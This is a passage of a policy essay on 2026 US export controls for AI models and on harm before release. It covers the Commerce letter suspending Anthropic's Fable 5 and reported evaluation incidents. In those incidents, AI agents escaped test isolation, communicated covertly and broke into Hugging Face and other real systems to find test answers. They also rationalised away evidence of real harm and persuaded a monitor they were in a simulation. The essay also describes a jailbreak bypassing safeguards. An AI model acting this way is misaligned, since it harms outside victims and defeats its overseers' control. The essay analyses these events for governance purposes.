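The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. That gap is serious if the controls were meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, but it makes more sense if they were meant to keep rival governments from getting models that American companies were already keeping secret. Export regulations already exempt published information, and requiring a licence to publish weights would have raised free-speech questions that a control on private transfers mostly avoids. Guarding a closed model would also have achieved little when anyone could download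 a better one.

Under the second exemption, the control would lapse for each closed model once open-weight models caught up. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly three or four months behind closed ones on general measures. If officials had used those measures, a closed model would have become exempt a few months after its release, however dangerous it was. If one company had published the weights of an exceptionally strong model, every weaker closed model would have become exempt at once.

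BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set conditions on how controlled weights were stored as well as on who could receive them. Firms headquartered in a list of trusted countries could receive the weights without a licence. They could keep them in most of the world, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and the building had to meet specified security guidelines. The storage conditions were sensible, because limiting who can receive the weights achieves little if a thief can copy them from an approved firm's servers.

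The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export regulations, including versions later fine-tuned or compressed. Without that provision, a company could have avoided the control by training its model in another country.

American companies could train any model at home, but the rule restricted some training by foreigners. Buyers in trusted countries who used a licence exception for chips had to promise to get permission before renting them out to train controlled models for companies based outside those countries. American cloud providers had to treat similar requests as a warning sign, because the customer could easily send the finished weights abroad. Officials evidently doubted that they could control the transfer of weights once a foreign company had trained the model.

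### A rule that nobody had to follow

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had told staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

A press release can't repeal a regulation, though several later accounts treat the rule as having ended with this one. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, and so was subject to the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

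The department had tried to complete the formal rescission that February by sending a final rule to the White House for review, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). That summer, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still listed the rescission among the bureau's plans. The bureau removed the entry for model weights in November 2026 as part of its new rule on rented chips.

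The Diffusion Rule is evidence of how officials would have distinguished building a model from sharing it, but not of whether that distinction would have worked in practice.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, both through hosted access only. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong protections against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

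On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. American citizens and permanent residents could in principle keep their access.

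Officials call this an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are quick and confidential, and often come before a public rule. Nobody had used one before to restrict access to a product for every foreigner in the world.

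According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter did not specify the risk.

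The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had no obvious motive to exaggerate the findings.

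In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so a standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear, fair rules based on technical facts.

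The company later tested other models on the same material. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models, could reproduce the attack demonstration.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a very different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks called the bypass grave and said it made a cyber weapon operable. He said the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

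Kessler defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which would review a licence application, had not reviewed the letter because the rules did not require it.

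Anthropic had a lot to lose, but its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government published no evidence against it. The Amazon report by itself seems a weak reason for an emergency order, but officials could still reasonably worry about the next bypass. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and that only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a bypass that unlocked those abilities broadly, though Anthropic expected someone would probably find one eventually.

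The June order also raised suspicion that the government was punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove a bad motive, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the criteria in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and remained in public use.

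### How the controls ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place.

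Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense because the government could name everyone who would use Mythos, whereas Fable was open to anybody. In two weeks, the government had in effect set up the kind of selective access that biologists wanted for the H5N1 papers. Anthropic already had a group of vetted partners and could switch on access for each of them, while the virologists would have had to send out documents that any reader could copy.

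On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

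The company had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests than before, particularly in ordinary programming. Fable returned on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on admitting more.

None of the conditions had much to do with foreigners. The government began with a rule about who could receive the models and ended up negotiating over how well the safeguards worked and how officials would test the next model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's public statement that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Export law gives the Commerce Secretary no general power to approve software for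 Americans, but Americans could not use Fable for 19 days.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June letter depended on the legal claim, untested in court, that a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the answers, and any use of the model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would have affected only the foreign employees who worked with them. For the same reason, the Diffusion Rule's entry for weights would not have helped Lutnick much, even though it was still in the regulations that June.

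Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against treating use as an export. The regulations define a deemed export as the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count, because nothing has been revealed. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers and learns nothing about its weights or design. BIS had also taken this view of ordinary cloud software. In three advisory opinions cited by Mayer Brown, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of a program is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

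Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. A bill can confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions.

The government could reply that a hosted model differs from other cloud software because a foreign company that distills it, copying it through its answers, may eventually get much of what the model can do. *Harvard Law Review* counters that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

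That comparison is good, though distillation may be easier and more valuable than reverse engineering a typical program. Even so, the argument would best support limits on bulk use, and it does little to justify barring a Canadian accountant who asks Fable a few questions a day.

The government has a better argument based on the model's answers. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled cyber weapon, that answer may be controlled technology, and the company has certainly released it. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable. It also matches the danger, because an attacker can get the model's help without seeing its weights.

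But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than a class of answers, and it named no controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Nearly everything Fable writes is unrelated to weapons. To justify stopping all of it, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

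Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, offers a more practical defence. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This could justify a short emergency order where the law allows one, but it can't create the legal authority to issue it. The letter also covered every foreigner, although the military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries. If the risk that a user in France could pass answers to someone in Russia were enough to justify this, a rule written for a few countries would always apply to the whole world.

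The critics appear to have the stronger case under the law as it stood in June. The most natural remedy would be a statute that covers remote use directly and says which models and users it applies to. Mayer Brown suggests that, until then, BIS could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category it keeps for newly controlled items, so that developers would at least know what worries the government.

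The courts may not settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block. The November 2026 rule on rented computing also left the question open, because it licenses chips and what data centres use them for.

### Foreign researchers and American customers

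The June order did not formally restrict research. Anthropic could keep training models, and the letter did not limit what its American staff could study. But its foreign employees needed a licence to use Fable or Mythos, even inside the United States. Lutnick exempted these employees two weeks later, but the exemption mentioned only Mythos.

Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic built its new filter during the suspension, so the restriction did not prevent the repair, though it may have slowed it. A permanent control would do more harm because AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. Some would leave, and others would never apply. The government would then be using a rule meant to limit the sharing of research to decide who could do it.

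Universities have the same problem with deemed exports, but it is harder to avoid in a company that builds AI models. A supervisor can sometimes keep a foreign student away from one controlled drawing, whereas the whole company works on the model, and its engineers also use it to write code.

The order had an even larger effect on American customers, whom it did not formally restrict. A company that sells jet engines knows its buyers and can turn away the foreign ones. A mass-market service doesn't know its users' citizenship, so it has to cut off everyone to comply with a ban on foreigners, unless it checks identities before it launches. A future rule could require such checks, but they would reduce privacy somewhat, and people would still borrow or buy accounts. Resellers already help Chinese companies disguise where their requests come from. Sorting people by nationality is much more practical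 for a small group of known partners, as with Mythos.

Some of the people who lost access were defenders. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Nobody has published evidence that it prevented an attack, and Anthropic says other models offered the abilities shown in the Amazon report throughout the suspension. A fair test would compare how quickly Mythos partners found and fixed flaws before and during the suspension, and check whether attackers who had been trying to misuse Fable gave up or switched models.

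Still, the order took a capability that may have been dangerous away from millions of people within hours, and the government could restore it when satisfied. Neither nuclear secrecy nor the Dutch export licence achieved this. Hosted models have a chokepoint in the servers they run on, which the developer controls. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* therefore goes too far, for these models, when it argues that export controls can function only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking goods.

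The order also worked because Anthropic complied the same night, though it disagreed publicly and then sent senior executives to negotiate. The company had recently filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and could not risk a long fight with the government. The nuclear companies that dropped their centrifuge research in the 1960s were similarly vulnerable to government pressure. Kessler told the House hearing that other AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's June executive order.

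Those tools work only while the developer controls the model. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after Fable's release. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had their own copies by the 12th, and the company could have done nothing about them. For an open-weight model, officials would have to act before release, and under the Diffusion Rule they would have had no power to do so.

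## Whether the harm waits for release

Controls on sharing rest on the assumption that a dangerous result does little harm while it stays with the people who made it. This is mostly true of a bomb design in a safe, but less true of an altered virus, which can escape from a laboratory. If an AI model is like the design, a government can leave training alone and control only who receives the model. If it is more like the virus, control at release comes too late, because the model can do harm before then.

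### How an unreleased model can do harm

A model can do damage by acting on its own. Developers now test models as agents, giving them a goal, tools and many hours to work. An agent that reaches the internet can attack a stranger's computer while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

People inside the company can also misuse a model, and they get access before the public does. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones, and that staff typically had unrestricted access to them. The institute worries mainly about foreign researchers, but an American employee could do the same harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one such internal model, which is more capable than Mythos 5.

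Safeguards for customers don't always cover insiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. The missing safeguard isn't evidence that any contractor wanted a weapon.

Theft is technically a failure to restrict sharing, but the risk exists only because the model was trained. The America First Policy Institute points out that if a foreign government stole an unreleased model, it would have better attack tools than the American officials and companies defending against it. Keeping a model from defenders therefore makes its theft more damaging.

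### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) had said earlier that it never intended to release this model.

The tests ran with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents were not supposed to be able to talk to each other either, but they found ways to do so and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

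The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the software it distributes, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings cover only the records investigators examined.

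Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many already had the answer they needed and kept going for days because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

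OpenAI then locked away the research model, delayed training runs and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. The incident contributed to the two-week training pause OpenAI announced that summer.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did not have to escape the test environment because someone had misconfigured it and left a connection open.

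In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 put malicious software online, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the activity.

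Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want, but it has since changed its mind. In a later assessment, it re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

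The correction affects whether controlling release is enough. If the open connection was the only problem, closing it is enough. But a model that explains away evidence that it is hurting real people is still dangerous when the connection is closed, and preventing harm then depends on the containment never failing.

Other testers had similar trouble. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after a misconfiguration by the contractor that had also run Anthropic's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access in its own tests, and counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

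The known damage was limited, and all of it came from cybersecurity tests in which developers had reduced the safeguards and asked the models to attack something. So the incidents show that harm can come before release, but they are little evidence of how bad it could get. They also show a problem with controlling only release. Someone has to test what a model can do before deciding whether to release it, and these break-ins happened during such tests. A stricter release rule would probably require more of this testing.

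Withholding a model doesn't help here either. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes how Anthropic kept a model called Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. The earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July also happened that April.

### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model "under development" qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, and help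 officials choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing models.

Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan reports that it covers only closed models, and that officials told companies to submit them as close to launch as possible. Mitchell reports that officials were considering adding open-weight models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works.

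The America First Policy Institute supports the order but thinks it has a large loophole, because the 30-day review applies only to models that a company plans to release. The review would not have covered OpenAI's research model or Anthropic's Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The words "under development" might allow officials to examine models earlier, but the institute finds it unclear whether they cover access or testing, or at what stage.

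It offers three remedies. Officials could interpret the existing framework to cover internal models. The president could require top companies to hand over any qualifying model as soon as it matches or beats the best they already have. Or companies could report regularly on what their internal models can do. The government would learn more from each, which seems worthwhile, but none would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Giving agencies early access would also create another place where someone could steal the model.

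During the review, according to Nolan, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes this to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict work inside the company through something like the access rules of a cleared nuclear facility, but only for a month at most, near the end of development, after staff may have been using the model for much longer.

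### Proposals to control development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards support for controlling development during 2026. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that in June he wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that posed unacceptable risks. In September, he called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

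In November, Amodei (2026) published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also give the government power to block risky training, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily and delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

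Amodei opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

Some critics think Dario Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

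Others distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which discusses the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules Amodei suggests are wrong.

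A power to block training would also depend on judgement. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, discusses a related scheme based on risk assessments and warns that their subjectivity makes it vulnerable to government malice or incompetence. That worry is reasonable, given that the June directive against Anthropic came without published criteria. And the proposed wait addresses only one danger. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing a model. Inside evaluators might have prevented it if they had seen the warnings in May and had the authority to stop the tests.

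Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". Advanced AI development would also stop until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. The agency would then monitor models at every stage of their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligent ones. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

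Some AI company employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told reporters that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If he is right, a rule on release would be almost irrelevant.

The bill's definition is its weakest part. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it. The definition also depends on a system's abilities, which a developer can't fully know before training, so a cautious company would have to stop well short of the limit. Reviewers of virus experiments face the same difficulty. An American ban would not bind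 China, though the sponsors also want the government to pursue international agreements and export controls.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. Democrats have since swept the midterm elections, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto it.

### Security and monitoring instead of a ban

A more modest answer is to continue the research in better-protected environments. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. These remedies are less drastic than forbidding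 research, and they leave the companies free to study how to make models behave better.

But these tests used past incidents, and OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. One kind of Anthropic monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

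Security efforts can also overlook the place where incidents start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company began a major security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, went undetected for even longer.

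A clean record would be some evidence that the new protections work, but it would take a lot of testing. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in to outside systems, or about one in 23,500. If a new setup had no such failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3/n. Anthropic would therefore need around 70,000 clean runs to be confident that the rate had fallen at all. It would need more than that in practice, because runs of the same test aren't independent (four of the six failures came from one test) and each new model may behave differently.

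Deliberately provoking failures would be quicker. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, and in the simulation that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which still leaves a great deal for the surrounding safeguards to catch.

The most useful evidence would come from outsiders running such tests against a company's live protections, using models and tricks the company had not prepared for. They would record what share of attempts were stopped, how long that took, and whether anyone acted on the alarms. They should also try to steal the weights. If the safeguards held as models became more capable, there would be little reason to forbid the work. But the case for stopping some training would be much stronger if an agent escaped a fully protected environment, or if a company again learned of a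 break-in after its victim did.

Detecting harm quickly helps less if the harm is irreversible. An hour's delay may be tolerable when an agent has stolen passwords that their owner can change, but not when the model could do something nobody can undo. The same detection record might therefore justify continuing work on one model and stopping work on a more capable one.

Some outside scrutiny has begun, but only with the companies' consent. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI also reported its incident to European regulators, whereas American state laws may be poorly suited to such events, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Without a duty to report what happens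 inside a laboratory, a government would struggle to tell a company with good safeguards from one that had not looked for problems.
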